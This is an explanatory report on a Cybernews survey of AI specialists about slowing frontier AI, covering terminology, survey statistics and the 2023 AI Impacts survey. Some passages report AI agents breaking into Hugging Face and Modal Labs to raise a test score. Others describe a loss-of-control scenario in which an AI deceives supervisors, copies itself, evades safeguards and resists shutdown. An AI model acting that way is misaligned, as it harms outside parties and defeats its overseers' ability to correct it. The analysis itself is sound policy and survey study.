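# The Cybernews survey of AI researchers on slowing AI development (November 2026)

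## What it means to slow AI development, and why researchers were being asked

In November 2026, the technology news site Cybernews reported that nearly four in ten of the 103 AI specialists it surveyed thought development of the most advanced AI systems should slow down. Most of the 103 named human misuse as the main risk.

Both findings depend on terms that people use loosely, beginning with "the most advanced AI systems". These are usually called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, answer a legal question and plan an experiment, unlike a program that can only read X-rays. Because the definition is relative, the systems it covers change as AI improves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account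 of how far AI now speeds up the company's own work, reports that in March 2024 its model Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours. Someone who wants to slow frontier AI is therefore talking mainly about models that do not exist yet, and may be quite happy for hospitals and banks to go on adopting existing ones.

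### Slowdown, pause and stop

In a slowdown, development continues at a deliberately reduced pace, which can still be fast. Anthropic estimates that the length of task a model can reliably complete now doubles roughly every four months, where it used to double every seven. That means task length grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate. A policy that only restored the earlier rate would therefore be a real slowdown, though models would still handle tasks about three times as long each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged this when he called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that "progress will still seem fast."

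Other slowdown proposals are much more drastic. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants to delay superintelligence (AI that far outdoes people at nearly all mental work) until 2040 by slowing, without stopping, the research that leads to it.

In a pause, some or all frontier development halts for a time, or until a condition is met. OpenAI went through a small pause in the summer of 2026. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. Training is the natural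 thing to halt because it is the long, expensive computation that produces a new model.

If one company pauses, its rivals can carry on, and most people who call for a pause mean a broader one. Anthropic argues that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to halt under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. It would also need rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. The condition for lifting it matters most in telling a pause from a stop, because a pause with a condition nobody could ever meet would be permanent.

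A stop means that frontier development ends with no planned restart, such as through a permanent worldwide ban on training any model more capable than today's. Debates easily shift between these ideas, as one did at a panel in November 2026. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training, and Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected to a training ban, which he described as "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). The objection has some force against a pause, since someone has to check for secret training while it lasts, and a stop would require those checks permanently.

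Journalists also mix the terms. In September 2026 the German news agency epd (2026) reported a poll under the headline *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* ("Large majority for a pause in AI development"), but wrote in the opening sentence that the public supported a "Verlangsamung", or slowdown.

The difference matters because people often favour one of the three and reject the others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarised its poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Futures Project supports a long slowdown partly because its researchers think nobody can prevent superintelligence. Anthropic would probably welcome a slower pace, and it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it thinks a pause by one laboratory alone would accomplish much less. Conversely, a researcher might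 think a slowdown useless because it would lead to the same dangerous system a few years later, but still support a halt until someone has a reliable way to test such a system for safety.

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies took a position short of all three in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary". A signatory could answer "no" to a survey question about slowing down today without contradicting the statement.

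A respondent who wants frontier development to stop may well not tick "slow", so the share who favour slowing can understate the share who think the present pace is too fast. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey, probably the Cybernews one, favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure and the "nearly four in ten" for slowing could both describe the same 103 people, since the larger figure also counts those who favoured stopping.

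### Human misuse, loss of control and recursive self-improvement

The survey's other headline finding concerned the source of the danger. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts who worry about catastrophe generally fear that people will either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it.

Human misuse is harm caused by people who use AI for bad ends, such as cyberattacks, weapons or fraud. For example, a gang might have a model write thousands of convincing emails that appear to come from a victim's bank. The model is then doing exactly what the gang wants. MIT Sloan's list of more serious misuses includes hacking, designing bioweapons and using autonomous weapons. The word "misuse" can also have a broader meaning. A University College London team that sorted the worries of more than 4,000 AI researchers counted "malicious use" and "misuse" as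 separate concerns, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Presumably "misuse" there also includes careless or unsuitable uses, such as a lawyer filing a brief full of cases that an AI invented.

Loss of control is harm caused by an AI system that acts against its developers' or users' intentions and that nobody can correct in time. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the severe form, in which a system with enough autonomy deceives its supervisors, copies itself, gets around its safeguards and resists any attempt to shut it down. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs are a mild example of how loss of control might begin. Agents given the task of doing well on a test attacked these two outside companies to do it. The break-ins fall well short of the severe form because people discovered them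 and OpenAI was able to halt its training.

Some cases involve both human misuse and loss of control over an AI system. Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to steal customer records from a retailer. To keep its access, the agent spreads to the retailer's suppliers, one of which runs a hospital's computers. The theft is human misuse, but the damage at the hospital comes from an agent that has gone beyond what the criminal intended and no longer responds to instructions. Two specialists could agree on all these facts and still name different "main" risks in a survey, one blaming the criminal and the other the agent.

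The distinction is still worth keeping because the two dangers call for different precautions. A filter that refuses questions about pathogens, for example, does little to protect against a model that deceives its developers. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Keeping control of a model depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

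A slowdown could help against human misuse of AI as well as loss of control, so a specialist who fears misuse may also want one. After the summer's break-ins, Altman said that companies might have to pace development to give time for "society to harden around some of these new capability levels". That reasoning applies as much to criminals as to runaway agents. If a new model makes it easy to find security holes, a few extra months before the next one let software makers fix more of them. So the two Cybernews findings are compatible.

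Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human work. In the simplest version, a model plans the experiments, writes the code and runs the training that produces a better model, which then does the same job faster. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that recursive self-improvement had not yet happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

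Parts of the loop already work. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4. (Anthropic warns against reading much into the 52, since the number depends on how much slack the original code contains. The comparison between models tells more.)

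The company has also had a group of Claude agents run a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open safety question. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Choosing what to work on is the largest part of the research process that Anthropic still leaves to people.

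Recursive self-improvement is a way of developing AI, not a harm in itself, but it comes up in arguments about slowing down for two reasons. First, if AI models could build their successors without human researchers, the pace of progress would depend on computing power instead of how fast people can think, and people would have less time to react when something went wrong. Second, it could make loss of control more likely. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend, and Anthropic thinks these faults could compound as each model builds the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. Many researchers doubt that recursive self-improvement would cause runaway acceleration. One reason for doubt is that when part of a process speeds up, the slower parts still limit the overall pace. At Anthropic, the volume of AI-written code has already made human code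 review a bottleneck.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

"AI researcher" and "AI specialist" are not protected titles, and surveys apply them to different groups of people. Academic authors are the easiest to find because their names are on published papers. They range from doctoral students to senior professors, and many work in areas such as medical imaging or robot arms and have never trained a frontier model. The University College London team asked about the worries of researchers in this broad sense, so its results describe a field in which only a small share of researchers work at frontier laboratories.

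Laboratory staff see models before the public does and can answer questions that outsiders cannot. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its newest model, and the median answer was about four times as much. But their careers, and often their savings, are tied to the companies whose pace is in question. Not all of them do research, and *Pacing the Frontier* carries the signatures of "employees", a broader group than researchers.

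Engineers who build products on top of existing models are an even larger group. They know well how the models fail in daily use, but their work does not require them to study how the next model might behave. A survey of "AI specialists" might include many of these engineers or none.

Policy experts work less directly with the technology than AI researchers do, but deal more with the question of what governments can do. The respondents in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* were foreign policy specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* presents the views of national security professionals, including former under secretaries in the US government and retired flag officers. Some surveys combine the groups, such as the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes*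 (2026), whose 272 "AI experts" came from the AI industry, academia, government and the community.

Which of these groups is best to survey depends on the question. A laboratory researcher can probably better judge how close recursive self-improvement is, while a former diplomat can probably better judge whether rival countries would keep to a pause. But a newspaper can use the headline "AI experts want a slowdown" for a survey of any of these groups, and two surveys can disagree simply because their organisers contacted different people.

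By the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading laboratories were themselves discussing whether to slow AI development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and that Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, both responded favourably. Cybernews reported its survey about two months later.

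## What Cybernews asked and what 103 specialists answered

Searches in early December 2026 did not find Cybernews's own report of the survey or any other page confirming its main figures. The sample of 103, the "nearly four in ten" figure and the result on human misuse are therefore second-hand, and the exact questions are unknown.

Cybernews is a news site that mostly covers computer security. On 6 November 2026, for example, it published *CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch targets rogue AI agents* (Radauskas, 2026), about a security company's product for shutting down rogue AI agents. In the article, experts warned that a company has to detect a rogue agent before it can stop one. Cybernews also ranks antivirus programs, compares VPNs (services that hide a user's internet traffic) and offers free tools such as a password leak checker. Sites that review such products often earn a commission on sales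 to their readers, but no account of Cybernews's income was found. It is also unclear whether its own staff ran the survey or hired a polling firm.

### The two results

If all 103 people answered the question about pace, "nearly four in ten" means about 39 to 41 of them. That leaves 62 to 64 people whose answers are unknown. They may have wanted a pause, a stop, the present pace or a faster one, or been unsure.

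The meaning of the 40 or so answers depends on which options the survey offered. If it asked a yes-or-no question about slowing down, the four in ten probably include nearly everyone who thought the pace was too fast. If "pause" and "stop" were separate options, the four in ten exclude the people who chose them, and adding those people could make a majority.

It would also help to know whether the question set any conditions. A specialist who supports a slowdown only if all laboratories join could say "yes" to one that binds every leading company and "no" to one that binds only American companies.

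Most respondents named human misuse as the main risk, which should mean at least 52 of the 103. The answer options matter here too, perhaps even more. Respondents who have to choose one danger from a short list may pick misuse because the others seem remote, even if they wouldn't have named it unprompted. The University College London team avoided this problem by asking an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", according to Responsible AI UK. The time frame could also matter, since a specialist might consider fraud the main risk this year and loss of control the main risk in ten years.

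The two results also don't show why anyone wanted a slowdown. If 40 people favoured slowing and 52 named misuse, all 40 could be among the 52, or none of them could. If none were, everyone who wanted a slowdown would have been more worried about something other than misuse. A table cross-referencing the answers to the two questions would show how far the two groups overlap, but none turned up. No results on recursive self-improvement or the chance of a catastrophe turned up either, and no comments from respondents.

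### Who the 103 were

The specialists' jobs and countries are unknown, as are how Cybernews found them, how many it invited and how many declined. Many of a security site's usual contacts deal with hackers and fraudsters for a living and might well put misuse first. If Cybernews drew on those contacts, that could explain part of the result, but there is no evidence either way.

It is also unclear whether respondents gave their names. A lab employee may be reluctant to tell a news site on the record that their employer should slow down.

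The dates of the survey are missing too, so it is unclear what respondents knew when they answered. By October they would have known about the break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs and about Amodei's call for a slower pace, but in the spring they would not.

### The Digital Journal article

The only press coverage that might concern this survey is Sandle's article of 7 November 2026 in Digital Journal, a Canadian news site, which reports that "more than half" favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The article's summary does not mention who ran the survey or how many people took part.

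The timing and subject fit the Cybernews survey, and the two figures are compatible. But the article's headline is about self-improving systems and catastrophic risk, whereas the Cybernews result on risk was mainly about misuse. One survey could have covered all of these, and journalists often pick different findings from the same results. Cybernews's publication date might help show whether the article describes its survey, because an article from 7 November is unlikely to describe a survey that came out later in the month.

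The match is plausible but not yet proven, so it is safer to keep the figures separate. Subtracting "nearly four in ten" from "more than half" would not show that at least a tenth of the 103 wanted to stop frontier development, because the two figures may come from different surveys.

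## How much 103 answers can show

Suppose Cybernews drew its 103 specialists at random from the whole field, all of them answered, and the question about pace was clear. The share who favoured a slowdown could still differ from the share in the field, because a random sample can include too many or too few supporters by chance. This difference is called sampling error. Its likely size depends only on the sample's size and the answers given, so it is the easiest weakness of a small survey to calculate.

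### Sampling error

If 4,000 of the 10,000 specialists in a field favoured a slowdown, a random sample of 103 specialists would contain about 41 supporters on average. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, would be the square root of 103 × 0.4 × 0.6, which is about 5 people. About 95% of random samples fall within two standard deviations of the average, so the pollster would usually find between 31 and 51 supporters, which is 30% to 50% of the sample.

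A pollster knows the count in the sample but has to estimate the share in the field. Cybernews's exact count is unknown, so this report assumes that "nearly four in ten" means 40 of 103, or 38.8%. If 30% of the field favoured a slowdown, random samples of 103 would contain about 31 supporters on average, and a count of 40 would be about two standard deviations above that. If 48% did, the average would be about 49, and 40 would be nearly two standard deviations below it. Any share between 30% and 48% could plausibly produce 40 supporters by chance, but shares well outside that range rarely would.

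The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson introduced in 1927, gives these limits directly. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, has a separate expression for each limit, and the two combine into one formula:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

p̂ is the share in the sample, n is the number of people in it, and z sets the level of confidence (1.96 for 95%). With p̂ = 0.3883 and n = 103, the top of the fraction is 0.4070 ± 0.0960 and the bottom is 1.0373, so the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 48%. If a pollster drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the field's true share. A count of 39 or 41 instead of 40 would move each end by about one percentage point.

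Pollsters often use a simpler formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), which gives 29% to 48% here. It does worse with rare answers. If 2 of the 103 had chosen some option, its lower limit would be below zero, while the Wilson interval would run from about 0.5% to 7%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the simpler formula's accuracy is also erratic. In samples of 100, its "95%" interval contains the true share 95.2% of the time when that share is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time when it is 10.7%. The paper also found that the Wilson interval and two rival methods give very similar results for samples of more than 40.

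The Wilson formula uses the size of the sample, not the size of the field, so the common objection that small surveys reach only a tiny part of the field has little bearing on the margin of error. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the University College London study by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), found 165,226 authors of recent papers in AI and related fields, and 103 people would be about 0.06% of them. A random 103 from that group would give almost exactly as precise an estimate as a random 103 out of 10,000.

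The small number of answers matters more when a result is close to half. If Sandle's figure of "more than half" for slowing or stopping came from the same 103 people, and 54 of them (52%) gave one of those answers, the interval would run from about 43% to 62%. Support across the field could then be anywhere from a clear minority to a clear majority. The lower limit would be above 50% only if at least 62 of the 103 gave one of those answers.

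The result on human misuse has the same problem, because "most" covers a wide range. If 52 people named misuse, the interval is 41% to 60%, so misuse may not be the main worry of most researchers in the field. If 80 did, the interval is 69% to 85%, and sampling error doesn't cast doubt on the majority.

Changes over time would also be hard to detect. If Cybernews repeated the survey with another 103 people, support for a slowdown would have to rise by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. To halve the width of the interval, Cybernews would need about four times as many people, or 412.

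### Who chooses to answer

All these intervals assume a random sample, and there is no evidence that Cybernews had one. Random samples of AI specialists are hard to get, partly because nobody keeps a full list of them. O'Donovan and colleagues made their own list from 43,325 papers and emailed 99,516 randomly selected authors. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, a response rate of 7.6%. The final analysis used 4,260 responses, or about 4% of the people emailed. Although the invitations were random, recipients chose whether to take part, and the researchers assume that this introduced some self-selection.

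Self-selection distorts a survey's result when people with one opinion are more likely to answer than people with another. This non-response bias can be much larger than sampling error. Suppose Cybernews invited 996 specialists, of whom 240 (24%) favoured a slowdown, and that one in six of those 240 answered but only one in twelve of the other 756 did. Cybernews would then have 40 answers in favour and 63 others, so 38.8% of the 103 respondents would favour a slowdown, compared with 24% of everyone invited.

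If the response rates were swapped, so that one in twelve supporters answered and one in six of the others did, the 40 supporters would have come from a group of 480 and the 63 others from a group of 378. The true share of supporters would then be 56%, but the survey result would be the same.

The general formula is s ÷ (s + r(1 − s)), where s is the share in the survey and r is how many times as likely supporters are to answer as everyone else. For a survey share of 38.8%, it gives:

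| Supporters' likelihood of answering, compared with others' | True share in favour of a slowdown |
|---|---|
| 12 times | 5% |
| 5 times | 11% |
| Twice | 24% |
| Equal | 39% |
| Half | 56% |

A moderate difference in response rates could hide a majority in favour of a slowdown. If people who did not favour one were about 1.6 times as likely to answer as those who did, the field would be evenly split.

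Some evidence suggests that opinions affect who answers surveys about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes two researchers who did not take part in a large 2023 survey of AI authors. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. If many sceptics did the same, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that such surveys attract people who get less email and people keen to be heard, who tend to be more junior. Even if she is right, this may not show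 the direction of the bias, because junior researchers could be either more or less likely than senior ones to want a slowdown.

More answers would not fix this. If Cybernews had invited ten times as many people in the first example, and they had answered at the same rates, 400 of the 1,030 respondents would have been supporters. The share would still be 38.8%, but the 95% interval would narrow to 36–42%. The survey would look more precise, but its interval would be even further from the true figure of 24%.

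Pollsters who survey the public try to correct for non-response by giving more weight to groups that are under-represented among respondents, such as young men. This requires reliable figures for the whole population, and there is no census of AI specialists. Weighting also fails if, within each group, the people who answer think differently from those who don't. For example, a pollster could match the proportions of professors and engineers and still hear mainly from those who are worried about AI.

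A higher response rate would help, and so would finding out what the people who didn't respond think. Cybernews could, for example, phone 30 specialists who ignored its invitation and ask them only the question about pace. If their answers were similar to the survey's, there would be less reason to worry about the others who didn't respond.

### How wording and answer options move the result

Even a random sample with no refusals can give very different percentages depending on how the question is worded. Suppose 40 of the 103 wanted a slowdown, 14 wanted a stop and 49 wanted neither. If "slow" and "stop" were separate options, 38.8% would choose "slow". If the question were a yes-or-no one about slowing down, the 14 who wanted a stop could also answer yes, raising the figure to 52.4%. That difference is larger than the distance from 38.8% to either end of its 95% interval.

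Surveys have asked about the pace of AI development in different ways. The 2023 survey offered researchers answers from "much slower" to "much faster" than the current pace. About 35% wanted development to be slower and 27% were content with the pace, according to the news site The Decoder. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether people agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). The Cybernews figure is also four in ten, but someone who is happy with the present pace can easily reject "as quickly as possible", so the two groups may hold quite different views.

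Asking whether AI is moving too fast is also different from asking whether to slow it down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which 64% of Americans said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a slowdown, perhaps out of fear that China would gain an advantage, which is President Donald Trump's objection.

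The University College London study also shows that the same people can answer a fixed list and an open question differently. From a list of possible negative effects, the researchers surveyed most often picked disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked them, without a list, what their single biggest worry was, the most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% the sourcing of training data, although use of data without consent had been in the top three on the list. Part of the difference comes from having to name one thing instead of ticking several, and part probably comes from seeing the options listed.

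Speed is an even clearer case. Just 1.6% gave an answer that the team classed as a worry about the speed of development, while four in ten in the same survey rejected developing AI as quickly as possible. These results are consistent, since people can have an opinion on something that isn't their greatest worry. But the share who favour a slowdown is therefore weak evidence of how much the issue matters to them.

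The result of an open question also depends on how people sort the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues assigned each answer to up to three of 51 categories. Nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of four categories: malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. So the share worried about how people use AI could be about 11% or about 25%, depending on which categories count. If Cybernews offered "human misuse" as one broad option, it may have collected answers that O'Donovan's team would have spread over several categories. That alone could explain much of the difference between "most" and 11%.

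Asking for a top three also produces higher percentages than asking for a single choice. If people ranked ten threats at random, each respondent would have a 30% chance of putting any given threat in their top three. IST, the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 72% of the national security professionals it surveyed put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats to US national security. The gap between that 72% and the London team's 11% does not measure the effect of format, because the respondents and the questions also differed.

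The most important detail in the question about pace may be who else would slow down. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios compared the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint.

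A pollster could measure how much coordination affects support by asking a random half of the respondents about a coordinated slowdown and the other half about a unilateral one. With only 103 people, though, the two groups would have to differ by about 19 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A poll this size might detect a large difference but would probably miss a 10-point one.

### What a small survey can still establish

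A defender of the survey could reply that it may be useful even without a precise measure of support, if it shows that many specialists who are not campaigners want a slowdown. That is much easier to establish than majority support. If a slowdown were a fringe view, held by 5% of the field, a random sample of 103 would contain about five supporters, and getting 40 by luck would be practically impossible. Non-response bias could produce 40 only if supporters were about 12 times as likely to answer as everyone else.

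That could happen if a campaign group passed the survey around its members. It seems very unlikely with ordinary invitations to a broad range of specialists, but how Cybernews recruited its respondents is unknown. The stronger reason to accept the claim is that about 35% of the researchers in the much larger 2023 survey also wanted slower development. The Cybernews result is consistent with that finding but adds little to it, and is too imprecise to show whether support has grown since.

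Small surveys are also good for collecting reasons. If 5% of supporters share a particular reason for wanting a slowdown, a random group of 40 supporters has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. An interviewer could then ask what kind of slowdown that person wants and what would change their mind. Forty good explanations could be more useful than another thousand multiple-choice answers, but no explanations from the Cybernews respondents have turned up.

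## The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI authors

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Many respondents had probably heard arguments for slowing down, because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* that March. Their answers show what published researchers thought about the pace of AI development three years before the Cybernews survey.

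Grace, Stewart and colleagues first released the results in a 2024 preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in October 2025. The answers on pace are the same in both.

### Recruitment and response

AI Impacts used publication to decide who counted as an AI researcher. It collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five large conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. That is not unusually low, since one analysis that Grace and colleagues cite would predict about 10% for a list this long.

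The list included doctoral students with one conference paper but not laboratory engineers who never publish. According to Scientific American, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics.

To reduce non-response bias, AI Impacts first ran a trial that offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered everyone $50 to complete the survey, which took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that opinions about risk would not affect who took part.

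Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, so Mitchell was right to suspect that such surveys attract junior people. The team checked whether groups like these differed in their forecasts about very advanced AI and its effects, and mostly found little difference. The checks did not cover the pace of AI development, where the shortage of industry researchers could matter more because a slowdown would affect their employers.

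### The question about pace

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so nobody answered all of them. Because the selection was random, the people who saw the question on pace should resemble all 2,778 respondents, apart from sampling error. AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), lists 675 responses to that question, about a quarter of the total.

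The survey asked what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and added, "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." Respondents could choose one of five speeds or "other". Grace and colleagues excluded the 29 people who chose "other", which seems to leave 646 of the 675 respondents. The published percentages support this, because all five match whole numbers of people out of 646, but 4.8% and 26.9% don't match any whole number out of 675.

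| Preferred rate of progress | Share | People, out of 646 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 31 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 193 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 174 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 147 |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 101 |

Press accounts that put "slower" at 34.7%, "faster" at 38.4% and the current pace at about 27% therefore agree with the paper. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* was less exact, giving about 35% for both "slower" and "faster". It also linked the result to whether AI development needs a pause, although the survey question did not mention one. A researcher who wanted a pause would have had to pick "much slower" or "other".

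Only 24 more respondents favored "faster" than "slower". Random samples of this size would often produce a gap that large even if the field were evenly divided between the two, so the survey does not show which side was larger. But more than three times as many respondents favored "much faster" as "much slower", a difference that chance would almost never produce.

The middle option makes the result easy to present selectively. About 65% of these researchers did not choose slower progress and about 62% did not choose faster progress, so a campaigner on either side could truthfully write that most AI researchers rejected the other's position.

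The instruction about "all projects" probably raised support for slowing, because it removes the worry that rivals would carry on at full speed. But it also rules out slowing frontier systems without slowing research on safety or medical AI, which is what some supporters of a slowdown want.

The question was also about what would make people optimistic, not what anyone should do. A researcher might feel more optimistic if AI advanced more slowly and still oppose every law that could slow it, perhaps because enforcement would give governments too much power. The 34.7% therefore measures how many would have welcomed slower progress, and the share who would have supported a policy to slow it could well have been smaller.

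Respondents were also much less likely to want slower progress than to worry about where AI might lead. 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad long-term outcomes, such as human extinction. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress was in that group, at least about 23% of respondents saw such a risk and did not choose "slower". Some of them may have expected the benefits to outweigh the danger, as 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Others may have preferred a different remedy, since 70% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did, twice the share who wanted slower progress.

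### Comparison with the Cybernews figure

If the Cybernews figure was 38.8%, it is about four points above the 2023 figure of 34.7%. Sampling error alone could easily explain the difference, since 34.7% is well inside the Cybernews interval of 30% to 48%. The 2023 figure has a narrower interval, from 31% to 38%. With samples of these sizes, the gap would have to be about ten points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

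A ten-point gap would not have shown a trend either, because the questions and the groups differ. AI Impacts surveyed authors from named conferences and a journal, while the backgrounds of Cybernews's specialists are unknown. AI Impacts also told people to assume that everyone would slow down equally, and Cybernews may not have. Either difference could hide a real rise in support or make support appear to rise when it hadn't.

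Even if a survey carefully repeated the 2023 question, "current speed" would no longer mean the speed of late 2023. Anthropic estimates that AI now improves faster than it used to, so someone who was content with the earlier pace and has not changed their mind could have answered "current speed" in 2023 and "slower" in 2026. A rise in support for slowing might therefore reflect faster progress rather than greater caution among researchers.

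Researchers' expectations can also change quickly. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called high-level machine intelligence. In its 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. Views on the pace of AI development may have changed just as fast since 2023, so the 34.7% is a poor guide to how the same researchers would answer today.

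### Did the questions presuppose a catastrophe?

The survey's best-known result, on extinction, drew most of the criticism. Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part, objected that some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He told Scientific American that almost any answer to such questions could be used to support alarming conclusions. He liked some of the questions but thought the survey concentrated on how much to worry when it should have analysed each risk carefully.

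Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He thought it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how or when extinction would happen or what the AI could do. In his view, such vague ideas distracted from more urgent problems that AI was already causing.

Other critics pointed to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts has received money from several backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival.

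Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She also noted that she had written a piece setting out the counterarguments to the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. In October 2025 she answered critics at greater length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argued that funding for this kind of work had been easy to find, which left little reason to please any particular funder. Half the respondents had rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. People who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines put the median chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, the same as respondents overall.

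That last point is good evidence that the 5% did not come from committed worriers. It doesn't answer van Erven's objection, because people who have barely considered a subject are the most likely to be guessing. Dietterich's complaint applies to some of the questions more than others. The survey told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence when it asked about AI's long-run impact on humanity. But its three questions specifically about extinction used the phrases "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", and did not tell respondents to assume that machines would ever outdo people at everything. The median answers to those three questions were still 5% or 10%.

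The pace question has no such assumption either, and does not mention extinction or any other harm. A researcher who thinks high-level machine intelligence is impossible can answer it without accepting anything they disbelieve. Van Erven's complaint about vagueness is the only part of the criticism that applies here. "Somewhat slower" could mean a tenth slower or half as fast, and the question doesn't specify how the change would come about.

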